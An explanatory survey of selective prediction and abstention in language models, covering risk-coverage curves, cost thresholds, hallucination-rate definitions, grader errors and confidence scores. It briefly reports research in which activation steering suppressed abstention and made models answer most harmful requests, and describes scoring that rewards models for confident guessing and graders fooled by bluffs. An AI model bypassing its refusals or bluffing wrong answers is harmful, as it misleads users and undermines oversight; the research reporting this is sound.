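# Selective prediction, abstention and conformal guarantees for language models

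## How a language model can decline to answer

Selective prediction means letting a predictor decline some questions so that the answers it does give are right more often. A language model can do this by replying "I don't know" or handing the question to a person when its answer would probably be wrong. Even the best current models could still benefit from abstaining. AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of factual recall across economically relevant fields. Its most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, gets 68% of the questions right, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a set of public leaderboards. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on the benchmark's main index, which penalizes wrong guesses.

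A selective system consists of a model that produces answers, a numerical confidence score that ranks them from most to least likely to be right, and a threshold on that score. The user sees an answer if its score is at or above the threshold; otherwise, the system abstains. The score need not be a probability, since only the order of the answers matters in deciding which ones to show. Some papers instead use an uncertainty score, where lower is better, and answer when the score is at or below the threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does this, and describes the central problem as choosing a threshold that lets the system answer as much as possible while keeping errors within a limit.

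The idea of declining to answer is much older than language models. C. K. Chow published a rule for rejecting uncertain inputs to pattern-recognition machines in 1957, and worked out its consequences in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold, which depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. Chow also showed that the system's error rate can be calculated without labelled data, from how its rejection rate changes with the threshold. An input at the threshold has a known chance of being wrong, so the error rate is found by raising the threshold and adding up these chances for the additional inputs rejected. Both results assume exact probabilities. A language model's scores may be badly off, so later methods need labelled questions.

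The formal vocabulary comes largely from *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010), which describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions (f, g). The function f assigns a label to every input x, and g(x) is the probability that the system gives that label as its answer. With a plain threshold, g is always 0 or 1. Coverage, or the answer rate, is the average of g over all inputs. Selective risk is the average loss on the answered inputs, E[loss × g] / E[g]. If every error has a loss of 1, this is the error rate among the answers given.

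El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied the limits of abstention. If the data has no noise and one of the candidate rules is exactly right, a learner that answers only where every rule that fits its training data agrees will never be wrong. With finitely many candidate rules, the share of inputs it must decline shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With infinitely many, some distributions force it to decline every input, even when the rules are linear classifiers. Questions put to a language model are not noise-free, so the model can't be expected to answer a useful share of them without any errors.

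### Likely error, policy, and questions without an answer

A system may also decline for reasons that have little to do with how likely it is to be wrong, and papers differ on what to call this. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer, whether because of the query, the model's lack of knowledge, or human values such as safety and privacy. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reserves "safety refusal" for requests that would be unsafe to answer and "epistemic abstention" for those the model cannot answer reliably. Selective prediction needs an even narrower definition, in which abstention means declining because the answer would probably be wrong.

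*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) includes a request for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door. A model that declines this request is applying a policy. It may well be able to explain how to pick locks, and making it more accurate would not change the decision. The paper also includes a question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out, which has no single answer because it doesn't specify which film of that name. Similarly, in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg but leaves out the dog's weight. A confidence score is the natural tool for a different kind of case, such as a request for the population of a small town in a 1911 census, where the answer exists and somebody could look it up, but the particular model being asked would probably get it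 wrong.

The border between missing knowledge and missing answers is easy to blur. Itai and colleagues illustrate missing knowledge with a question about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. No model could know its author, so the question really belongs with those that have no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues list six kinds of question on which a model should abstain:

- the answer is unknown to anyone;
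- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal viewpoint;
- the context lacks a key detail;
- the user's intent is unclear.

They acknowledge that the kinds overlap. The question whose answer has changed is arguably just one the model is likely to get wrong, since it does have a correct answer.

Counting policy refusals as abstentions lowers the answer rate for reasons the threshold does not control. If the test includes unanswerable questions, every direct reply to them is an error, and a confidence threshold prevents the error only when the confidence score is low. Wen and colleagues warn that model confidence captures answerability poorly. Among the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, all since replaced by newer ones, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined to answer ranged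 from nearly all on one dataset to nearly none on another.

These kinds of declining are distinct but not independent. Lim and colleagues altered the internal activations of three models to suppress abstention, using only harmless questions to find the alteration. The models then answered between 72% and 100% of harmful requests in a separate test. Itai and colleagues also found that increasing or decreasing one kind of declining changed the other kinds too. Anyone who reduces a model's abstention by altering its activations should therefore retest its safety refusals.

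### Counting answers and errors

With N questions, C correct answers and E wrong ones, the definitions reduce to counts, as in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026):

- answer rate = (C + E) / N
- selective risk = E / (C + E)

A third quantity, the joint error rate E / N, is the share of all N questions that the system answers incorrectly. It equals the answer rate times the selective risk. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, note that some work on abstention bounds an un-normalized quantity of this sort instead of the selective risk. Readers therefore have to check whether a claimed error rate is a share of all questions or only of those answered.

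In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions, and a grader (a person, a rule or another model) labels each answer right or wrong. The answers are ranked by a confidence score and split into five groups of 200. From most to least confident, the groups contain 4, 14, 32, 60 and 90 errors. Each step down in the confidence threshold accepts one more group.

| Groups answered | Answer rate | Errors in the group added | Total errors | Selective risk | Joint error rate |
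|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 4 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 40% | 14 | 18 | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 32 | 50 | 8.3% | 5% |
| 4 | 80% | 60 | 110 | 13.8% | 11% |
| 5 | 100% | 90 | 200 | 20% | 20% |

The same model with the same score is wrong on 2% or 20% of its answers, depending on the threshold. An error rate of 2% therefore means little unless the answer rate is reported with it. Selective risk is also an average, so it can hide a higher error rate among the last answers admitted. At an answer rate of 60%, the selective risk is 8.3%, but in the third group, the last admitted, 32 of 200 answers are wrong, or 16%.

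Abstention also withholds correct answers, which the table does not show. When the system answers three groups, it withholds 400 answers, of which 250 are right and 150 are wrong.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes one way to formalize this trade-off, the bounded-improvement model, which selects the strategy with the highest answer rate among those whose selective risk stays within a target. With a target of 10%, the selected strategy answers the first three groups in the example and, if errors are spread evenly within the fourth, another 50 questions from that group. It makes 65 errors in 650 answers.

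A system that never answers has a joint error rate of zero, but its selective risk is undefined because the denominator, the number of questions answered, is zero. Lee and colleagues by convention set the selective risk of such a system equal to the permitted limit. To combine results from several tests, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* divides total errors by total answers instead of averaging the percentages. The two methods can give very different results. If a system makes 5 errors in 10 answers on one test and 10 in 990 on another, the average of the two error rates is 25.5%, but only 1.5% of all the answers are wrong.

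### The risk curve

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against the answer rate as the threshold moves through its whole range. In the example, it climbs from 2% at the left to 20% at the right. The right-hand end is the model's error rate when it answers everything, so the choice of confidence score affects only the rest of the curve. If the score were no better than shuffling, the curve would be a flat line at 20%. A perfect score would rank all 800 correct answers first, keeping the curve at zero up to an answer rate of 80%, after which it would rise.

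Confidence scores differ a great deal in practice. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two of them for the small model Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. One score is an average log-likelihood, roughly how probable the answer's words are under the model. The other comes from prompting the model to check the answer. When the model answered 80% of the questions, the error rate was 36.9% with the likelihood and 27.1% with self-checking. With a 10% error rate allowed, it could answer 0.9% of the questions using the likelihood and 46.3% using self-checking. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, however, a summed likelihood did better than self-checking.

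Papers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) sorts the points by answer rate and adds up the areas of the trapezoids under them. In the example, this gives about 0.079 if the risk is held at 2% to the left of the first point. The flat line would score 0.20 and the perfect ranking 0.02.

The area is useful for comparing scores on one fixed set of answers, but less useful for other purposes. It gives weight to answer rates nobody would use, and it falls when the model becomes more accurate. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models for accuracy alone, and the area shrank in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and score. In many of these, the score had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Builders probably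 learn more from the risk at the answer rate they need, so *Knowing When Not to Answer* also reports the risk at answer rates of 80% and 90%.

### A filter outside the model or a habit inside it

In the methods described so far, a filter outside the model uses a score to decide whether to withhold the answer. The alternative is to train the model to reply "I don't know" itself. Zhang and colleagues call the two approaches selective answering and abstention training. Adjusting the filter's threshold can move it along the whole curve of selective risk against answer rate, whereas a trained model normally has a single point on that curve, and changing it tends to require retraining.

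Systems that answer different shares of the questions are awkward to compare. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has a lower joint error rate (0.05% against 8%), but the second answers far more of all the questions correctly (72% against 4.95%). Neither figure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Abstaining at random also lowers the joint error rate. If the system in the 1,000-question example withheld a random half of its answers, its joint error rate would drop from 20% to about 10%, while its selective risk would stay at 20%. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the filter's threshold so that both systems answer the same share of questions,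 and then compare their selective risk.

Commercial models vary widely in how often they abstain by default. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right option was on the list, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time, and the Claude models abstained between 36% and 49% of the time. These abstentions were not necessarily mistakes, as the model may not have known the answer. When a wrong option replaced the right one, so that every choice was wrong, abstention rose by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two of the eight models. These results cover a single specialist field, but they suggest that a high abstention rate is a poor guide to whether a model abstains on the right questions.

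### Calibration sets and exchangeability

Builders usually set a filter's threshold by testing the system on a calibration set of labelled questions that were not used in training. If the 1,000 questions in the example are the calibration set and selective risk is limited to 10%, the builder might have the system answer only the top three groups, where the selective risk is 8.3%.

Chance partly determines whether the error rate on the next 600 answers will also stay under 10%. If the true error rate at that threshold were 8.3%, a new batch of 600 answers would commonly contain about 37 to 63 errors, or 6% to 10.5%. A guarantee has to allow for this variation, with a wider margin when the calibration set is small.

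It also depends on whether the new questions resemble the old ones. The usual condition is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the questions does not depend on their order, so a new question could equally have been one of the calibration questions. Independent draws from a fixed source are exchangeable. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, because cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable even though each card changes the odds for the next. The condition fails if the calibration questions come from old exams and the users ask about last week's news. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that use errors on past cases to derive guarantees about new ones, relies on this condition in its basic form.

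Lee and colleagues object that deployed systems rarely operate under such conditions. The questions change over time, and some users may be trying to cause errors. Labels are also scarce. A real system usually gets only a thumbs up or down on the answer it showed, not a correct answer to compare it with. When it abstains, the user has no answer to rate.

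## Choosing which error rate to limit

Before choosing a threshold, a builder has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. This is more than zero, and so better than abstaining, when

p > L / (1 + L).

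If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer (L = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the penalty is nine times the reward, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%. A confidence threshold t corresponds to a penalty of L = t / (1 − t).

In the 1,000-question example, the five groups of answers are right 98%, 93%, 84%, 70% and 55% of the time. If all the answers in a group have the same chance of being right, the rule leads to these choices:

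| Penalty L | Answer if chance of being right exceeds | Groups answered | Selective risk | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 | 20% | 800 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 20% | 600 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 | 8.3% | 400 |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 4.5% | 220 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 | 2% | 120 |

The cost rule sets a standard for each answer separately, whereas a limit on selective risk applies to the average.

A limit on selective risk and the cost rule can lead to very different decisions when the mix of questions changes. With selective risk limited to 10%, the system in the example could answer 650 of the 1,000 questions. Now suppose users also send 1,000 easy questions that it always gets right. If it answers all 2,000, it makes 200 errors, which is exactly 10%, so the limit allows it to answer even the least confident group, where 45% of the answers are wrong. The cost rule would treat the original 1,000 questions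 just as before.

Abstaining often carries a penalty too. If the system loses h points for handing a question to a person, it should answer when p > (L − h) / (1 + L). With L = 9 and h = 1, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%.

The rule also requires the confidence score to be a probability. If the score only ranks the answers, a builder can instead try different thresholds on labelled questions and keep the one that earns the most points.

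### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, which amounts to setting L to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this practice helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence.

Their account begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that the resulting "base model" will usually produce some false statements even if all its training text is true. The proof relates generating true statements to the task of telling true statements from false ones. It imagines a mixture, half true statements drawn from the training distribution and half random false ones, and classes a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements.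 In the simplest case, without prompts, the result is

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (classification error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. Both subtracted terms are typically small. A person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, for example, and the standard pretraining objective pushes δ towards zero.

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that hasn't learned that birthday can't tell the true date from false ones. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

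A finished system can still avoid false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer only the questions covered by its database or calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never make a false statement. Later training could teach a language model to abstain too, but developers also want high scores on well-known tests. Under accuracy scoring, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, so any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

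Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a 10-point rubric under which "I don't know" might score lower than a passable answer that contains falsehoods.

Models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right, 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model was two points more accurate but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would rank the newer model higher.

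Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. They suggest an instruction that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and includes the scoring rule, under which a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (They give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams have long penalized wrong answers in this way and told candidates about the penalty.

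Penalties for errors were already common in research on hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They propose first that tests state the penalty, because a model can't adapt to a threshold it has not been given. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one may both be behaving sensibly under different assumptions, and their ranking depends on a penalty that the test's designer didn't disclose. If the penalty were stated, the same model could do best at every threshold, and testers could check whether its answers become fewer and more accurate as the threshold t rises. They also propose adding these instructions to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since a few specialist tests will have little effect if the main leaderboards still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has taken a step in this direction. Its Decision Index includes the multiple-choice questions from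 Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for abstention, and adds an option to decline.

The argument about scoring is nearly a tautology, because "I don't know" answers lose to guesses under accuracy scoring whatever the model believes. How many of real models' false answers come from this incentive is an empirical question. Answering it would require training similar models under different scoring rules, which Kalai and colleagues did not do. OpenAI says in its summary of the work that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

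Stating a penalty also does not make a model's confidence accurate. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it can follow an instruction to answer only when more than 90% confident and still be wrong on 40% of those answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in their framework. It treats all errors as equally bad, counts a long biography with one false date as wrong, and does not cover questions whose meaning depends on something the user left out.

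There is some evidence that models respond to a stated rubric. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, describe an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. All four abstained more often when the prompt offered partial credit for abstaining. The experiment also tested a simple filter, which asks the model the same question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The filter reduced both false answers and accuracy. It improved the net score when the prompt stated the rubric and lowered it when the prompt did not. The experiment tested prompting, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if developers trained models for such scores.

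The proposal also doesn't settle what the penalty should be. Horokh and Rizzo give the example that misjudging an elevator's capacity is far worse than getting an obscure acronym wrong. Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds in a public benchmark will be somewhat arbitrary. A builder with a particular use in mind can choose a less arbitrary threshold by estimating how much harm an error and an abstention would each do in that use.

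### Three error rates from one test

Published results often give a "hallucination rate", which may be neither the selective risk nor the joint error rate. One influential definition comes from the AA-Omniscience benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its questions span 42 topics and have short, exact answers, which the models can't search for. The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than answering wrongly, but not by how much.

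A grading model labels each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark's main score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so L = 1 and the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

Because the denominator leaves out every question the model got right, the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. A user who has just received an answer needs the selective risk instead, and an operator who wants to predict how many errors a day's traffic will produce needs the joint error rate.

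It is possible to work out all three from the published scores. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, around 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If r is the share of questions it got right and w the share it got wrong, then

- r − w = 0.54
- w = 0.11 × (1 − r)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives r = 0.65 / 1.11, or about 59%, and w is about 5%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) directly reports an accuracy of 58%, which agrees with r within rounding. Ignoring partial answers, the model answered about 63% of the questions, and its selective risk was 0.046 / 0.632, or about 7%. Carbon's error rate was therefore 5%, 7% or 11%, depending on the definition.

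The same calculation for three other models gives:

| Model | Right | Wrong (joint error rate) | Selective risk | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 21% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gives 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 would rank first of the four models with a penalty below about 0.5. Carbon would lead from there up to a penalty of about 4, and Argon would lead above that. These thresholds assume that the penalty doesn't change the models' answers, but a model told of a higher penalty might abstain more. A builder could also filter out Fable 5.1's least confident answers.

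The developers of all four models face much the same accuracy-based leaderboards, yet the models' hallucination rates range from 4% to 69%. These incentives evidently leave developers a good deal of freedom to make models more cautious, even if most tests don't reward caution.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a much lower hallucination rate for Carbon on the same benchmark, 4.2%. This rate is inconsistent with the other results, because a model that answered 58% of questions correctly and had a 4.2% hallucination rate would have a net score of about 56. The rate is probably Argon's, which was the lowest on the leaderboard. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, also reported that Carbon's rate was higher than Argon's.

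Three newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, have since overtaken Carbon on Artificial Analysis' general index of model ability, according to the company's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That index doesn't show how often they give wrong answers on AA-Omniscience.

The hallucination rate is an awkward target because it can rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 100 wrong, and abstains on 300. Its hallucination rate is 100/400, or 25%. It then learns the answers to 200 of the questions it used to decline. It still makes 100 errors, but its hallucination rate rises to 100/200, or 50%, even though its selective risk falls from 14% to 11%.

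This affects at least one prominent ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a general index that gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. At Fable 5.1's figures, replacing an abstention with a right answer would raise both accuracy and the hallucination rate, and their effects on the index would nearly cancel out.

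A model can also have a low hallucination rate and a high selective risk. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, against 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, while GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong. Although Haiku answered far fewer questions, its selective risk was 58%, against 56% for GPT-5, leaving out partial answers.

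Only three of the 36 models tested at launch had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this ranking as a limitation and suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for errors. The ranking seems reasonable, though, if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, because most of the models then did more harm than good by answering these hard questions.

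The top score rose from 4.8 to 54 within a year, but this measures progress only roughly because the questions changed. The set shrank from 6,000 questions at launch to 3,000 now. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version, so the true improvement is probably larger than the difference between the two scores.

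### Errors by graders

All these rates count the answers a grader labelled wrong, and the grader can be mistaken. Every statistical guarantee built on such labels has the same limitation. For example, a guarantee that selective risk stays below 4% means only that the grader would mark fewer than 4% of the answers wrong.

Suppose the grader passes a fifth of wrong answers and makes no other mistakes. If it marks 4% of the answers wrong, that is only four fifths of the errors, and the true rate is 5%. Graders can also fail right answers. If a grader passes a share m of wrong answers and fails a share f of right ones, then

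true selective risk = (measured risk − f) / (1 − m − f).

If the grader passes 20% of wrong answers (m) and fails 1% of right ones (f), a measured risk of 4% corresponds to a true risk of about 3.8%. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel because right answers far outnumber wrong ones. When the error rate is low, right answers marked wrong can therefore make up much of the measured risk, even if the grader rarely makes that mistake.

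A larger calibration set doesn't correct for errors the grader misses. It only gives a more precise estimate of how often the grader marks answers wrong, so a person has to check the grader. If the grader marks 40 of 1,000 answers wrong and has missed a fifth of the errors, there are 10 more among the 960 it passed. A random sample of 100 of those 960 will contain no errors about a third of the time, so a useful check needs several hundred.

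The grader's mistakes may also be unevenly spread. A false answer that sounds plausible could well receive a high confidence score and also be marked correct by the grader. Raising the threshold would then remove the obvious errors first and leave the ones the grader is most likely to miss. Checks should therefore include plenty of answers from above the threshold, since users will see these.

Language models now do much of the grading, and Kalai and colleagues note that they may sometimes accept a wrong answer given as a bluff. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade AA-Omniscience because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three alternatives they tried.

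Some disagreements come from the grading instructions rather than the grader's ability. Under the AA-Omniscience instructions, a grader should accept "100.2 million" when the reference answer is "100 million", but mark "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28. The grader should also accept 1.75 meters for a person whose height is 1.73 meters, but reject "1.5" for a software version when the reference is "1.5.0". Each choice is defensible for some purpose, but a hospital or a law firm might set different rules.

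The builder also has to decide how to count partial answers, which the calculation for Carbon left out. If 3% of all questions had received a partial answer and the builder counted these as errors, Carbon's selective risk would be about 11% instead of 7%.

The reference answers can also be wrong. For its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis corrected the answers to two questions in a test of recall from long documents and switched to an updated grading model. It warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. A builder who changes the grader or corrects the answer key should regrade the calibration set and set the threshold again.

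## Scoring how likely an answer is to be wrong

A filter is only as good as the confidence score it uses to rank answers. Builders can choose from six main kinds of score.

| Score | What it measures | Extra cost per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | How probable the answer's words were | None | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | Probability the model gives to "true" when asked about its answer | A short call, plus any sampled alternatives | Token probabilities |
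| Stated confidence | A number the model writes when asked | A few words | Text only |
| Agreement | Share of repeated answers that match | Several more answers | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | How widely repeated answers differ in meaning | Several more answers, and comparisons between them | Text only, in its simplest form |
| Probe | A prediction from the model's internal activations | Almost none, after training on labelled questions | Internal activations |

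Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A random score gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The score in the 1,000-question example has an AUROC of 0.77 if all the answers in a group share the same score.

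### Scores from a single answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The sequence log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens in the answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the sum is −0.80, which corresponds to a probability of 0.45 for the whole answer. Longer answers get lower sums, so many systems divide the sum by the number of tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this correction has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification.

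The log-probability of an answer also depends on both uncertainty about the facts and the number of ways to word the answer. A model may put nearly all its probability on Paris as the capital of France but split it among several sentences that give that answer.

Another score is the lowest token probability in the answer. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used several scores to decide which math problems the small model Qwen3-4B should solve and which it should hand to a stronger system. They measured the decisions by macro F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for the two choices. The lowest token probability reached 0.76 from one answer, so the four additional answers used by agreement (0.78) and semantic entropy (0.75) made almost no difference in this case.

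P(True) scores an answer by asking the model to check it. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt lists several sampled answers, repeats the main one, and asks whether it is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true". The prompt can also include up to 20 worked examples, which require labelled questions.

Stated confidence is the simplest score to get, since the model writes a number such as 85%. But the numbers can be too coarse to be useful, because no threshold can separate answers that have the same score. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers on one multiple-choice test.

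In Kumaran's main experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, then later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Over 46 combinations of model, test and prompt, the rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect partly whether the model will choose to give its answer, regardless of the evidence for it. This means a low rating and a later abstention are not independent evidence of an error.

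### Agreement and semantic entropy

A system measures agreement by generating several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculating the share that match the most common answer. This works well for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but free text requires a way to decide whether two differently worded answers match.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues generate one answer with little randomness, which is the one the user would see, and ten more with greater randomness. A language model then compares the ten and groups two together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the answers' distribution across these groups.

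Suppose ten sampled answers about when a railway station opened include six for 1874, three for 1876 and one for 1881. The group shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

Other splits give different values:

| Sizes of the groups | Agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 0.33 |
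| 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.23 |
| ten groups of 1 | 10% | 2.30 |

Lower entropy means more confidence. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded answers would have an entropy of 2.30 even if they all gave the same year. This version counts the answers in each group, so it needs only the generated text. The standard version weights each group by its token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well.

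The result depends on how the judge groups the answers. If four of the six answers for 1874 give "June 1874" and two give only the year, a strict judge might split them, raising the entropy from 0.90 to 1.28. Farquhar and colleagues describe a real case in which the judge put a date and a bare year for the launch of a television service in separate groups. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) proves that a judge whose error rate varies from pair to pair can change how quickly the estimate improves with more samples, even if the error rates are known.

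Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, while P(True), entropy without grouping, and a probe scored between 0.69 and 0.70. The models were from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now old.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, where the answer changes from one sample to the next. It can't catch a misconception that the model repeats every time. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy from five samples reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92.

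### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts whether an answer is right from the numbers the model computes internally. It needs labelled questions for training and a model whose activations the builder can read. It can run before the model has written anything, so the system can abstain without paying for an answer. (Larger models trained to judge answers develop the same idea further.)

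The main risk is that a probe learns something specific to its training questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that a probe did worse when they tested it on a different question set from the one they had trained it on.

### Ranking answers and giving true probabilities

A score is calibrated if it gives true probabilities, so that 70% of answers scored 70% are right. Calibration is separate from ranking answers well. If every answer in the 1,000-question example had a score of 80%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the system could only answer everything or nothing. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which would be zero here.

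Conversely, halving every score would ruin calibration but leave the ranking intact. If the builder also halved the threshold, the system would answer exactly the same questions, so thresholding requires only a good ranking. Calibration matters for the cost rule and for showing users a number they can read as a probability.

Confidence signals with similar calibration errors can differ greatly in how well they rank answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found calibration errors of about 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for agreement and 0.037 for an internal score, too close to tell apart statistically. But agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, so accuracy varied much more between low and high agreement than between low and high stated confidence.

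The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the score depends on both calibration and ranking. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) used it to test the stated confidence of 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five models did worse than this baseline. Those five might still rank their answers usefully, since overconfidence alone can produce a bad Brier score.

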